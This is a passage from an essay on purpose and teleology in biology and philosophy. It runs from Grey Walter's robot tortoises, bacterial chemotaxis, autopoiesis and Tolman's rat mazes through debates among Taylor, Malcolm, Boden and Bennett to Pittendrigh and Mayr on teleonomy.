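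This was an ingenious use of a defect in the circuit, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. In a BBC newsreel Elsie heads straight for the hutch, almost certainly because someone had disabled the steering. The lamp later set fire to the hutch, and nobody fitted a charger in its replacement. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside".

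Even if the cycle had worked, the tortoise would have been steering towards the lamp in its hutch, not seeking the charger, because low charge only stops it from avoiding bright lights. Its trip across a room, round a chair and into the hutch would have looked very much like a hungry animal going to its food. But a similar lamp in the opposite corner might have drawn it there until its charge ran out, as a decoy draws a torpedo.

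This is a reason to deny that the tortoise detects a need for the charger, but it does not settle whether the tortoise has that need. A sailor with scurvy, for example, needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it and does not crave it.

Jonas replied in "A Critique of Cybernetics" that cyberneticists had reduced animals to perception and movement and left out need, which connects the two. Living things, he wrote, are "creatures of need". They must keep taking in matter and energy to exist, and they perceive and move because of that need. Unlike a machine, which still exists when it isn't running, an organism ceases to exist if it stops, so it has something to lose.

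Walter could have left a tortoise with a flat battery for a month and it would have worked again once charged, but a mouse left without food for that long dies. The battery's current drives the tortoise's motors but does not become part of them. Jonas made the same point about fuel in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), arguing that petrol passes through an engine without becoming part of it, while an animal's food becomes part of the animal. On this view, "the tortoise needs charging", like "the car needs petrol", means only that the machine will not do what we want otherwise.

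But laboratories can keep bacteria frozen for years, then thaw and grow them. A deep-frozen bacterium has practically no metabolism, yet it still exists. Jonas could reply that the cold preserves the cell's structure, which the cell must normally maintain itself. A warm bacterium without food gradually breaks down because it cannot replace its parts, while the robot tortoise's wheels last just as long with a flat battery as with a full one. This is a good reply, but it makes the difference between organism and machine depend on how quickly parts decay, which looks like a matter of degree.

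An engineer could also store everything the tortoise learned in a memory that a power failure would permanently erase. The tortoise would then have something to lose by running out of charge, but few people would conclude that it cared about its battery.

Jonas therefore needed more than the fact that organisms are easily destroyed. He held that an organism is *concerned* about its own existence, and he took his evidence from human life. We know from experience what hunger is, and since humans evolved from simpler organisms, he found it implausible that purpose began with us. This is a good reason to look for purpose in apes and dogs, but it does not establish how far back purpose goes. Our ancestry goes back through single cells to chemicals that were not alive, and concern could have begun anywhere along the way.

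### Machines as products of life

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who had also trained as a doctor, complained in his 1952 essay *Machine and Organism* that people had nearly always used machines to explain organisms and hardly ever the reverse. Like Kant, he contrasted organisms, which build and repair themselves, with machines, which need a mechanic. He knew that some machines regulate themselves, but he thought this self-regulation still had to be traced back to the people who had attached the regulator.

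Canguilhem found the same dependence in Descartes's animal machine. Descartes imagined God making a machine as much like a human body as possible, so the living body had to come first as the model. Canguilhem concluded that Descartes had only appeared to remove purpose from life, because he had put all of it into the machine's construction. Canguilhem also called machines organs of the human species. A hammer, for example, extends the arm's power to strike.

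He said that machines have more purpose than organisms, at least if purpose means being fitted for one particular job. Organs are more versatile than machine parts, which usually do one thing. He described an experiment in which the biologist Courrier moved a placenta from a pregnant rabbit's uterus to her abdominal cavity, where it attached to the intestine. Courrier also removed her ovaries. The placentas still in the uterus aborted, but the one on the intestine came to term.

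Canguilhem added that there are no monstrous machines. A two-headed lamb is abnormal, but we cannot distinguish the normal from the pathological by physics alone. We judge whether a clock is working or broken by what its owner wants from it, whereas a lamb can be ill whatever the farmer wants.

Perry's and Canguilhem's arguments both limit what follows from the fact that organisms build machines. Perry had argued that a mechanism's origin is separate from its operation, and a tortoise would steer the same way whoever had soldered it. Canguilhem restricted his conclusion to machines that cannot construct themselves. In lectures of the late 1940s, von Neumann had already outlined a machine that could assemble a copy of itself from a stock of parts, and engineers have since made machines out of living cells.

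His argument works better as a warning about the order of explanation. The lamp in the hutch was there to guide tortoises because Walter wanted it to, so we cannot explain Walter's wanting by saying that he has a purpose in the way the lamp does. A cyberneticist can avoid this circle by explaining Walter's wants through feedback in his brain, since feedback does not require a designer. Canguilhem's objection is therefore good against explaining life by the purposes of artefacts, but weak against explaining it by mechanisms that artefacts happen to share.

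### How a bacterium finds food

Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* compares the tortoises' simple reactions to light with bacterial "intelligence". The comparison is fairly close. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a *run*. When one or more of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles*, then points in a new and largely random direction.

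In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published measurements from a microscope that could follow a single swimming cell. On average, runs lasted 0.86 seconds and tumbles 0.14 seconds. The cells swam about 14 thousandths of a millimetre a second, so a typical run covered roughly six body lengths. When an attractive amino acid was more concentrated in one direction, runs in that direction lasted longer, while runs the other way were about as long as usual. The cell gradually moves towards food only by delaying its next tumble when conditions are improving, without turning towards the food. Biologists call such movement *chemotaxis*.

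To do this, the cell has to compare the present with the recent past. In the same year, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this by suddenly mixing bacteria into a stronger solution of an attractant. The solution was uniform, so the cells could not have detected a difference between places, but they still tumbled less. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg later measured how cells responded to a brief pulse of attractant. Runs became more likely for about a second, then less likely than usual for about three. In effect, the cell compares the last second with the three seconds before it. A much longer comparison would be useless, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell off course within about ten seconds.

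If the attractant stays at its new level, the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling after a delay of seconds to minutes. This is *sensory adaptation*, much as people adapt to a smell. An attractant reduces tumbling by lowering the activity of the cell's receptors. One enzyme slowly raises that activity by adding small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another removes the tags. In a model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997, the first enzyme works at a constant rate and the second removes tags only from active receptors, so the two rates balance at only one level of activity.

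Suppose, as a simplification, that the receptors' activity equals the effect of the tags minus the effect of the attractant, and that the usual activity is 10. At each step, the effect of the tags changes by half the difference between 10 and the present activity.

| Stage | Effect of attractant | Effect of tags | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Attractant arrives | 8 | 10 | 2 |
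| After 1 step | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| After 2 steps | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| After 3 steps | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| Eventually | 8 | 18 | 10 |

The correction in the cruise control described earlier depended on the present error, so the error could not disappear completely and the car settled slightly below the set speed. The tags instead add up past errors, so the correction can continue after the error has gone. Engineers call this *integral feedback* and use it to remove shortfalls like the cruise control's. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback.

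Experiments already supported the model. Uri Alon and colleagues had raised the level of the tag-adding enzyme to as much as fifty times normal. The cells' usual rate of tumbling and the time they took to adapt both changed, but the cells still returned almost exactly to the rate they had before the stimulus. The model predicts this result, which would be a strange coincidence if the cell depended on finely balanced quantities of each enzyme.

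The goal state of the integral loop is a certain level of receptor activity, which keeps the receptors sensitive to the next change. Nothing in the loop specifies food, so the bacterium does not seek food by the same means as a torpedo seeks a ship. If we identified the cell's purpose with the goal of this loop, we would have to say that the bacterium swims in order to keep its receptors at their usual activity. That seems to mistake part of how the cell navigates for its reason for swimming.

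The tortoise resembles the bacterium more than the torpedo does. The tortoise and the bacterium both search by turning and keep to a heading when the signal is good. The tortoise also has a simple form of adaptation. Because a capacitor links its two valves, a faint, steady light stops the steering only for a moment, while a stronger one stops it for as long as the photocell faces it. Walter compared this with the way living things adapt to faint stimuli but keep responding to intense ones.

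The tortoise and the bacterium can also make similar mistakes. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use as food, and that mutants unable to digest a certain sugar still swim towards it. These chemicals mislead the bacterium much as a misplaced lamp misleads the tortoise. Energy supply also affects how both move. The tortoise responds to a low battery, and *E. coli* has a receptor called Aer that makes its swimming depend on the state of its energy supply. If the bacterium has purposes of its own and the tortoise doesn't, the reason can hardly be how they steer.

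### Making the thing that steers

The bacterium differs from the tortoise much more obviously in how it uses its food. In a rich broth, *E. coli* can double everything it contains and divide in about twenty minutes. It builds its receptors, flagella and outer membrane from what it takes in. The tortoise could not make a replacement for one of its own valves, although Walter remarked that the one thing it could not produce was another tortoise.

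In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this kind of self-production the definition of life. They called it *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which regenerate the network and form the boundary between it and its surroundings. In a bacterium, for instance, the membrane lets in nutrients and holds the cell's chemicals together, and those chemicals make new membrane. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own parts.

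Maturana and Varela called living systems autopoietic *machines* and argued that purpose and function belong to an observer's description of a system, not to nature. A cell's reactions depend only on the present state of its parts, and the observer adds that they happen "in order to" keep the cell alive. Jonas described a torpedo in a similar way, as parts acting blindly on one another, but Maturana and Varela applied this picture to organisms as well.

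Varela later changed his mind. In "Life after Kant" (2002), he and Andreas Weber combined autopoiesis with Kant's account of organisms and Jonas's account of need. They argued that a system that continually produces itself also establishes a point of view from which its surroundings matter. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism, such as a bacterium, that has to build itself from the materials around it. On their account, organisms therefore have intrinsic purposes.

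Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this argument in "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005). Self-production is all or nothing. A bacterium with enough food for a day produces itself, and so does one that will run out in ten minutes. If purpose requires only self-production, neither bacterium is doing better than the other until one of them dies. But an animal that avoids danger seems to respond to its situation getting worse.

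Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, the ability to detect that one's state is moving towards the limit of survival and to act in time. This brings back Ashby's essential variables, but with a reason for their limits, which the homeostat lacked. A cell's limits are the points at which it can no longer produce itself. Adaptivity also makes the theory more demanding, because a cell that merely happened to survive on a steady supply of food would be alive but would not yet have purposes.

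Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich proposed a different answer in "What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?" (2017). They started from the idea of a *constraint*, something that channels a process without being used up by it. An enzyme that splits sugar is a constraint because it comes out of each reaction unchanged. But enzymes break down over time, and ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, have to replace them. Ribosomes in turn need energy, which splitting sugar releases. Each constraint therefore depends on others that depend on it, an arrangement Mossio and Bich call *closure*.

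Closure lets us say what an enzyme is for without mentioning a designer. The enzyme splits sugar, and the cell can keep making such enzymes because earlier ones split sugar. The effect helps explain why its cause exists, without backward causation, because past effects help produce later enzymes. The goal is the continued existence of the organisation itself. A receptor that leads the cell towards food is part of the same closure, but a tortoise's motor is not, even when it carries the tortoise to a charger.

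The theory also offers the account of interests that Bedau left open. It distinguishes a bacterium, whose different constraints maintain one another, from the vortex in a bath, which keeps itself going for a while but has no such set of constraints. Whether this difference gives the bacterium interests is still open to dispute, because someone who doubts that a vortex has interests may ask why a more elaborate kind of self-maintenance should create them.

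### Action, artefacts and norms

Nahas calls the view of Mossio and others the autonomy theory, and groups its difficulties under action, artefact functions and norms.

Actions are difficult for the theory because animals do many things that do not help keep them alive. A Pacific salmon swims hundreds of miles upriver to spawn and then dies. A defender can say that the salmon's organisation continues in its young, but the individual salmon has not maintained itself. Even when an activity does help, the theory may not explain a particular action. It can explain why a cat has the ability to hunt, since hunting feeds the cat. But the cat went round the left side of the shed this morning because it was trying to cut off a mouse, whether or not the chase helped its metabolism.

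Artefact functions raise a related problem. A corkscrew is for opening bottles, but it doesn't maintain itself, and opening bottles may do nothing to maintain its owner. We could explain its existence by its effects, since people keep making corkscrews that work, but they do so only because they want their bottles open. If so, we have to understand people's goals before we can understand what corkscrews are for, and many of those goals have little to do with survival. Nahas therefore holds that a thing has a function when it contributes to an agent's goal by taking part in a goal-directed activity.

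The difficulty about norms is that "this keeps the organism going" does not obviously imply "this is how the organism ought to work". If an enzyme stops working and the cell dies, closure explains how one led to the other, but to call the enzyme's stopping a *failure*, we have to treat the cell's survival as a standard. The autonomy theorist can reply that this standard comes from the cell itself, because the cell, unlike a clock, depends on its own activity to exist. That seems to answer the worry about where the standard comes from, but a sceptic may still see only a condition for the cell's continued existence.

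The philosopher Denis Walsh bases his account of agency on what organisms do in their surroundings, and leaves open what they are made of and how they maintain themselves. In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), he describes an agent as a system that can pursue goals by responding to its circumstances as *affordances*, meaning opportunities or obstacles for it. For example, a duck can land on a pond, but a wasp may drown in it. We can tell whether something is an agent by observing whether it has a repertoire of responses and uses those that suit its goal as conditions change.

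On this ecological account, a goal explains behaviour without being one of its causes. A bacterium's receptor chemistry explains how it came to prolong its run. The goal explains why doing so was appropriate, and why the bacterium would have done something else if the food had been elsewhere. The two explanations are compatible. The account also deals more easily with the salmon and the cat, because it does not require goals to serve survival.

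But on the ecological account, the tortoise seems to qualify as goal-directed after all. Walter's machine approached lamps from many starting points, got round obstacles and turned away from glare. An observer who did not know what was under the shell could well say that the machine used a repertoire to reach a goal. Nahas thinks that the autonomy theory gives a fuller account of what an agent physically is but restricts the content of teleological explanations too much, while the ecological account offers richer explanations but risks leaving it unclear when they apply.

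His own remedy is to add that an agent pursues a *way of life*, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over its whole life cycle. A bacterium's feeding, swimming, growth and division fit together in this way. The tortoise's activities also fit together to some extent, since it explored, avoided obstacles and was supposed to go home to recharge. It had no life cycle, because it did not grow, repair itself or reproduce. But anyone who excludes it for that reason makes self-production part of the test for agency, which the ecological account was meant to avoid.

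## The rat in the maze: can purposive explanation be reduced to mechanism?

Suppose a rat finds food in a maze by turning right at a junction. It may have learned to turn right, or it may have learned where the food is. As long as it starts from the same point, it will make the same run in either case. But if an experimenter starts it from the opposite side of the junction, a rat that learned the turn will go right again and miss the food, while a rat that learned the place will go left.

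Psychologists cared about this difference because it seemed to decide between two theories. Stimulus-response theorists, of whom Clark Hull was the most systematic, held that a rat acquires habits, in which a stimulus, such as the sight of the junction, sets off a movement, such as a right turn. They thought a habit grew stronger each time the movement led to food. Edward Tolman, the purposive behaviourist, held that the rat learns what leads to what and acts on this knowledge when it is hungry. If Hull was right, psychologists could replace talk of a rat's purposes with talk of stimuli and movements.

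### A place or a turn

In 1946 Tolman and his Berkeley colleagues Ritchie and Kalish ran two groups of rats in a cross-shaped maze. Both groups started sometimes from one end of the cross and sometimes from the opposite end. One group always found food in the same arm, while the other always found it by making the same turn (Goodman 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*).

| Start | Food for the place group | Correct turn | Food for the turn group | Correct turn |
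|---|---|---|---|---|
| South end | East arm | Right | East arm | Right |
| North end | East arm | Left | West arm | Right |

The rats had to make ten runs in a row without an error. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that only three of the eight rats in the turn group managed this within 72 trials, but every rat in the place group did. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can learn either a turn or a place, but that heading for a place is "simpler and more primitive".

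Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and McCutchan soon reported the opposite. They trained rats from a single starting point, in a room that looked the same on every side except for one reflecting disc just outside the maze. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. Goodman points out that even a rat that followed the disc might only have learned to run towards it. A stimulus-response theorist could say the same of Tolman's place group, because a rat that runs towards the window whenever it reaches the junction will turn left from one end and right from the other.

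In 1949 Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews added that Tolman's place group had always run in the same direction (east in the table). They separated direction from place by moving the whole maze around the room, so that rats had to run one way from one position and the opposite way from another to reach the same spot. These rats made more errors than any other group. In 2003, however, Skinner and colleagues found that rats have this trouble when experimenters slide the maze sideways but not when they rotate it. A rat in a maze that has moved a little to the left sees much the same view as before, and may not notice that it is starting from somewhere new. Whyte found the same pattern in rats swimming to a hidden platform.

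In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the dispute and concluded that nothing in a rat's nature makes it a place learner or a turn learner. Rats tend to learn places in rooms full of landmarks and turns in bare rooms. Practice matters too. Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats to make one turn and tested them from the opposite end after 28 trials and again after 56. Most went to the old place on the first test and made the old turn on the second. When the experimenters temporarily inactivated part of the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain, before the second test, the rats went to the old place again. They apparently still knew the place after turning had become a habit.

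The same rat can make the same run for different reasons at different times, and an experimenter can find out the reason for a given run by changing where the rat starts. But this does not settle whether knowing a place is itself a kind of mechanism.

### The blocked path

In a companion paper, *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted that "this rat expects food at location L" had come to mean little more than that a hungry rat would run down the path they had trained it on. Stimulus-response theorists could accept every such statement and replace "expectation" with "response tendency".

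They therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which a hungry rat expects food at a location if, when its usual path is blocked and others are open, it takes the path that points straight there. They acknowledged that a definition cannot be true or false, but experiments could test whether any rat satisfied this one.

Researchers trained 56 rats to cross a round table, go through an alley and follow a path that turned left, then right, then right again to a food box. After five complete runs, they blocked the alley, removed the food box and the rest of the old path, and set twelve long straight paths around the table at intervals of ten degrees. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 took the path that ended four inches from where the food box had stood. If the rats had chosen at random, four or five would have taken it. Only 9 per cent took either of the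 two paths closest to the original one, as rats might if they had learned only the first part of the route.

Almost two thirds of the rats failed to take the short cut, which Tolman and colleagues blamed on too little training. A more serious problem is that the room's only lamp stood six inches behind the food box, so the rats may simply have run towards the light. The experimenters replied that the rats had met the beam head-on during training, but met it at an angle of 50 degrees on the short cut. If the two angles were similar enough to set off the old response, the paths on either side of the short cut, where the angle differed by only ten degrees from the short cut's, should have attracted many rats too, but only five rats took them.

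This is a good answer to the suggestion that the rats had a habit tied to one view of the lamp, but a weaker one to the suggestion that they steered towards the lamp, as Grey Walter's tortoises did. A tortoise on the table would also have preferred the path that led to the lamp to the neighbouring paths. Moving the lamp before the test would have helped separate the two explanations.

Tolman and colleagues defended the word "expectation" with an example. Someone who reads and believes a sign saying there is bread in the kitchen makes no particular movement as a result. She may do nothing if she isn't hungry, but if she is, she walks downstairs from the bedroom or comes in from the garden. All these movements have in common is that each takes her to the kitchen from where she is.

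### Explaining a movement by what the goal requires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 cybernetics paper) built an account of purpose on this pattern in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He held that to explain behaviour teleologically is to say that it occurred because the goal required it. The rat turned left from the north end and right from the south end because each turn was the one it needed to reach the food. A *teleological law* generalises over such cases, and under it the rat's movement depends on being the one that leads to the food, rather than on a particular sight or smell.

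Such a law does not require backward causation, in which the later meal would cause the earlier turn. When the rat is at the junction, it is already true that a left turn would take it to the food. This is a fact about the layout of the maze and the rat's position, and it would hold even if the experimenter lifted the rat out a second later. The law can also be tested, because anyone who inspects the maze can work out which turn the goal requires before the rat moves, and the rat may then go the other way.

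Taylor spent much of his book on the experiments of Hull's and Tolman's followers. He argued that stimulus-response theorists could not find stimuli and movements that went together as regularly as their theory required. The successful runs were alike in leading to the food, so the theorists had to keep revising their account of the stimulus to fit each new result. But he did not claim to have shown that the rat's behaviour had no mechanistic explanation. The failure of one mechanistic theory leaves room for others, and he thought the evidence did not yet settle the question.

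A teleological law is *basic* if no deeper law explains it, but it can be true without being basic. A thermostat, for instance, lights the furnace whenever keeping the room at 20 degrees requires more heat. This is explained by a deeper law, that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. The deeper law also explains exceptions, such as why the furnace stays off in a cold room when someone holds a lighted match near the strip. Taylor held that behaviour is purposive in the full sense only if the basic laws that govern it are teleological. Only research could show whether this was true of animals, though philosophers could explain what it would mean.

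A robot that finds its way round a building with a map, and works out another route if someone blocks a corridor, can follow the same teleological law as the rat. This weakens the evidence Taylor could draw from mazes. If a machine with known circuits can pass every test that a rat passes, then passing them cannot show that the rat has no underlying mechanism. The robot does not refute Taylor's analysis, though, because he can say that the teleological law is true of the robot but not basic, as with the thermostat.

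We would have to look inside the rat, and physiologists have since done so. They have found cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Goodman reviews strong evidence that learning a place depends mainly on the hippocampus, and that learning a turn depends mainly on part of the striatum, a region that includes the caudate nucleus. These findings don't fully explain how a rat gets to its food, but they are the kind of evidence Taylor asked for, and they favour a mechanism.

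### A list or a law?

The physiologist Denis Noble thought that Taylor's position had a deeper fault, which could be found without an experiment. He objected, roughly, that Taylor seemed committed to the view that an animal's behaviour could differ because its goal required something different, without any corresponding difference in its physical state. Noble recalls that the philosopher Anthony Kenny introduced him to Taylor's book and encouraged him to write the critique, which appeared in *Analysis* in 1967.

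If the rat turns left at the junction on one run and right on another, something in its eyes, brain or muscles presumably differs between the two runs. A physiologist could then list each state of the rat alongside the movement that follows it. The list would cover every movement that the teleological law covers, without including food as a goal. If the list is complete, the teleological law seems to have nothing left to explain.

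Taylor published a reply two months later. The best answer open to him is that a list of past cases is not yet a law. We can't use it to predict what a rat will do in a new maze unless the listed states share something we can recognise in the next case. If all they share is that each occurs when the movement listed beside it leads to food, we need the teleological law to extend the list. This is a good objection to the list, but it does not show that the teleological law is basic. A physiologist may still find what the states have in common, as an engineer can for a thermostat.

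The argument continued in the journals for several years. D. H. Mellor accused Taylor of two fallacies in 1968, and L. G. Holborow replied in a 1970 article that Mellor was mistaken.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett kept Taylor's form of explanation but dropped the demand that it be basic. He developed his version in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) and summarised it in *Cognitive ethology* (1983), a comment on a paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Bennett calls an animal *A/G* if it is placed and built in such a way that doing A soon will get it G shortly afterwards. A rat for which turning left would lead to eating is therefore turning-left/eating. An animal has G as a goal if, for any A that it can physically do, it does A whenever it is A/G.

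No real animal meets this condition. Bennett points out that he could decide to feed any animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal could then get food by doing so, but it would have no way of knowing this. He therefore changes the condition to require that the animal do A whenever it *registers* that it is A/G, where registering is a broad notion that includes belief.

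The short-cut experiment shows that registering must allow for error. On the day of the test, the food box was gone and none of the paths led to food, so the original law cannot explain why the rats took any of them. With Bennett's change, we can say that 19 rats registered, wrongly, that the straight path led to food. But then we need to explain what makes a state of the rat's brain a mistake about food, the same difficulty that arose with the cat at the empty mouse hole.

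Bennett allows that every movement an animal makes may have a mechanistic explanation. A teleological generalisation is still worth having if it covers a class of events that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. If one mechanistic generalisation, or perhaps two or three, can cover the same events, we should prefer mechanism because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely.

His example is an animal whose goal seems to be escaping from leopards. Suppose we discover that it contracts certain muscles in a fixed way whenever it smells a certain chemical, and that this accounts for all its escapes. We should then stop saying that it is avoiding leopards. We can test this by letting the animal see a leopard without smelling one, or by putting it where its usual movement would not get it away. If it still escapes, the generalisation about leopards accounts for escapes that the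 one about smells cannot.

Tolman's cross-shaped maze is a test of this kind, since it changes the turn that leads to food. An earlier Berkeley experiment changed the movement more drastically. In 1930 Macfarlane reported that rats that had learned to swim through a flooded maze could still find their way to the same place when he put in a floor and they had to wade, using different muscle movements.

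On Bennett's rule, a homing torpedo does not need a teleological explanation, because one generalisation about sound and rudder angle covers its whole course. Grey Walter's tortoise, with its four combinations of motor speeds, is a borderline case. The rat clearly does need one for now, but that depends partly on what scientists have managed to discover or put into words. If someone found one simple neural law that covered all of a rat's journeys to food, Bennett would have to say that we should stop explaining them by its goal, even though nothing about the rat had changed. That is acceptable if the question is which explanation to use, but odd if the question is whether the rat has a goal.

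Not every behaviourist wanted to reduce behaviour to muscle movements. B. F. Skinner counted anything that pushed a lever down as a lever press, whether the rat used a paw or its nose, and explained lever pressing by the results of earlier presses. He called such behaviour *operant* and described it as essentially the field of purpose. *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (Ringen, 1976) used Taylor's own analysis to argue that Taylor was wrong to treat all behaviourist research as mechanistic. Ringen thought, however, that this analysis gave only fairly limited support to Skinner's claim about purpose.

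### The man on the ladder

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and former student of Wittgenstein, argued in "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968) that a complete mechanistic account of human movement would leave no room for reasons. He imagined a neurophysiological theory that gives sufficient causes for every bodily movement except those produced by outside forces. In his example, a man climbs a ladder to get his hat, which has blown onto the roof. We ordinarily say he climbed because he wanted the hat and believed climbing would get it. The imagined theory would explain his movements by the state of his nerves and a law that any body like his makes those movements whenever it is in that state.

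Both explanations could be right if the explanation about the hat depended on the explanation about the nerves. The law that the furnace lights when the room is cold depends in this way on how the metal strip bends, and it might have been false if the strip were made of a different metal. But Malcolm held that the principle behind explanation by reasons is not a law of this kind. The principle is that someone who wants something, believes that an action is needed to get it, and has nothing to stop or dissuade him will perform the action. Malcolm thought this was part of what it means to want something, so no discovery about nerves could explain why it is true or show it to be false.

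Malcolm concluded that the neural and purposive explanations compete. If the state of a man's nerves was enough to make him climb a ladder, he would have climbed it whatever he wanted or believed. Since the theory covers everyone, nobody would ever act for a reason if it were true. Malcolm added that stating a theory is an intentional act, so if mechanism were true, nobody could state it. This would not make mechanism false, just as a man can be asleep even though he cannot tell us so.

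The weak step is the claim that the man would have climbed no matter what he wanted. The bending of the metal strip is enough to light the furnace, but the furnace would not have lit in a warmer room, because the strip would not have bent. Similarly, if the man had not wanted his hat, his brain would presumably have been in a different state and he would have stayed on the ground. Alvin Goldman replied along these lines in "The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose" (1969).

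Malcolm's point about meaning does not close this gap. Perhaps part of what "thermostat" means is that a working one switches on the heat when the room gets too cold, and no discovery about metals could refute that. But whether the box on the wall is a working thermostat depends entirely on its metal and wiring. Similarly, it may be part of the meaning of "want" that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, but whether a man wants anything depends on his brain.

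Some philosophers still side with Malcolm. Williamson's thesis, *Mechanism and Rationality*, argues that mechanistic and intentional explanations of behaviour are incompatible and answers several theories that try to combine them. The hardest problem for those theories to resolve is the one raised earlier by the cruise control's stored voltage. A critic can say that the state of the man's brain moves his legs because of its chemistry, just as the voltage moves the throttle, and that it makes no difference that the state is about a hat. Goldman's reply shows that the man would not have climbed without the desire, but it does not show that he climbed because of what the desire was for.

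### Irreducible descriptions, ordinary machinery

Margaret Boden's *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972) defended a position between Taylor's and Hull's. She agreed with the defenders of purpose that psychologists cannot translate statements about purposes into statements about physical causes. She also agreed with the mechanists that purposive behaviour depends only on physical causes. These claims are compatible because the first is about what statements about purposes mean, while the second is about what has to happen in an animal or machine for them to be true.

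The man on the ladder shows why translation fails. When we say that he is climbing to get his hat, we describe his climbing in terms of how he sees the situation. The statement is true even if the hat has already blown off the roof into the next garden. A physiological description of his muscles and nerves contains no claim, true or false, about a hat. Boden traced this feature of purposive language to the internal models that people and animals use to represent their surroundings. She argued that such models could be physically built, and took computer programs as evidence.

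The user of a chess program may explain that it castled to protect its king. An engineer could account for the same move by following every voltage in the machine, without mentioning a king. The engineer's account leaves out no causes, but it doesn't show what this move has in common with a similar move by the same program on a computer with quite different circuits. The explanation in terms of the king shows this, and it also helps us predict what the program will do if its opponent brings up a rook.

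Boden's argument is strong against anyone who infers, as Malcolm did, that a complete mechanism would leave no role for purposes. It is weaker as a defence of Taylor, because he claimed more than that purposive vocabulary is irreducible. He thought that fully purposive behaviour had basic laws of a different kind, and on Boden's view such laws need not exist. A rat could have a map of the maze and take a short cut because it expects food at the end, even if the chemistry of its nerves produced all of its behaviour.

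Bennett criticized this way of distinguishing purposes, though he directed his criticism at Dennett. Dennett had mentioned that in statements about beliefs and desires, replacing one name for a thing with another can make a true statement false. The man may want the hat on the roof without wanting the hat that a pigeon has just fouled, even if they are the same hat. Bennett objected that knowing this does not help an observer decide whether an animal has beliefs or desires. The observer needs to know which changes in the animal's circumstances to look for, and what the animal would do in each if it had the goal.

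The two approaches therefore work best together. Boden explains how a rat's goal could be real without adding to the causes in its brain, and Bennett explains how a psychologist could discover the goal by moving the food, the starting point or the lamp. But neither explains why the rat has this goal rather than another. We can ask the programmer why the chess program has its goal, but nobody programmed the rat to look for food. Taylor's law doesn't answer the question either, because it applies only once we have settled what the rat is looking for.

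## The turtle laying her eggs: purpose explained by natural selection

A female sea turtle crawls up a beach at night, digs a hole with her hind flippers, lays about a hundred eggs in it, covers them with sand and goes back to the sea. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh remarked that for a while his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid her eggs, but not that she came ashore *to* lay them. They were afraid of suggesting that laying the eggs, which had not yet happened, had caused her to come ashore.

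Pittendrigh thought this fear was misplaced, because we can describe something as directed at an end without claiming that the end causes anything. He suggested the word *teleonomic* for such descriptions, since "teleology" had too bad a reputation. According to Nahas, Pittendrigh listed three changes that had made it safe for biologists to talk about ends again. They no longer thought of evolution as progress towards perfection, they understood natural selection better, and engineers who built end-seeking machines had "sanctified the use of teleological jargon". Pittendrigh later told the biologist Ernst Mayr that the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had strongly influenced him.

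The social psychologist Floyd Allport, who had studied under Holt and Perry at Harvard, had already used "teleonomic" in 1937 for describing people by the purposes they seem to be carrying out. Allport wanted to avoid saying that a trait of kindness inside a man causes his kind acts, because he thought a trait was only a convenient way to predict what the man would do. Nahas found no evidence that Pittendrigh knew of Allport's use of the word.

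Pittendrigh held that living things are end-directed because they are organised, and that an observer can often see what a feature is for, such as escaping or getting food, without knowing its history. History matters for explaining how the organisation arose, which he attributed to natural selection. But he also counted a tidy room and an army as organised for an end, and he never explained what about organisation gives it an end. A tidy room has one because somebody wants it tidy, but the turtle's nesting can't be explained that way.

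### A program for the journey

Mayr, a Harvard zoologist, took up Pittendrigh's word and changed its meaning. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, which he considered equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species has evolved a genetic makeup that makes it respond to the right signals. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to migrate. A cold air mass with northerly winds had passed over that day.

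The shortening days and the cold air are *proximate causes*, which act on the bird during its own lifetime, while the winter shortage of food and the evolved constitution are *ultimate causes*, which belong to the history of its species. Bock traces the two terms to a 1938 work by Baker. Mayr used them to divide biology between functional biologists, who ask how something works, and evolutionary biologists, who ask why it exists. By "why" he meant "how come?", not "what for?".

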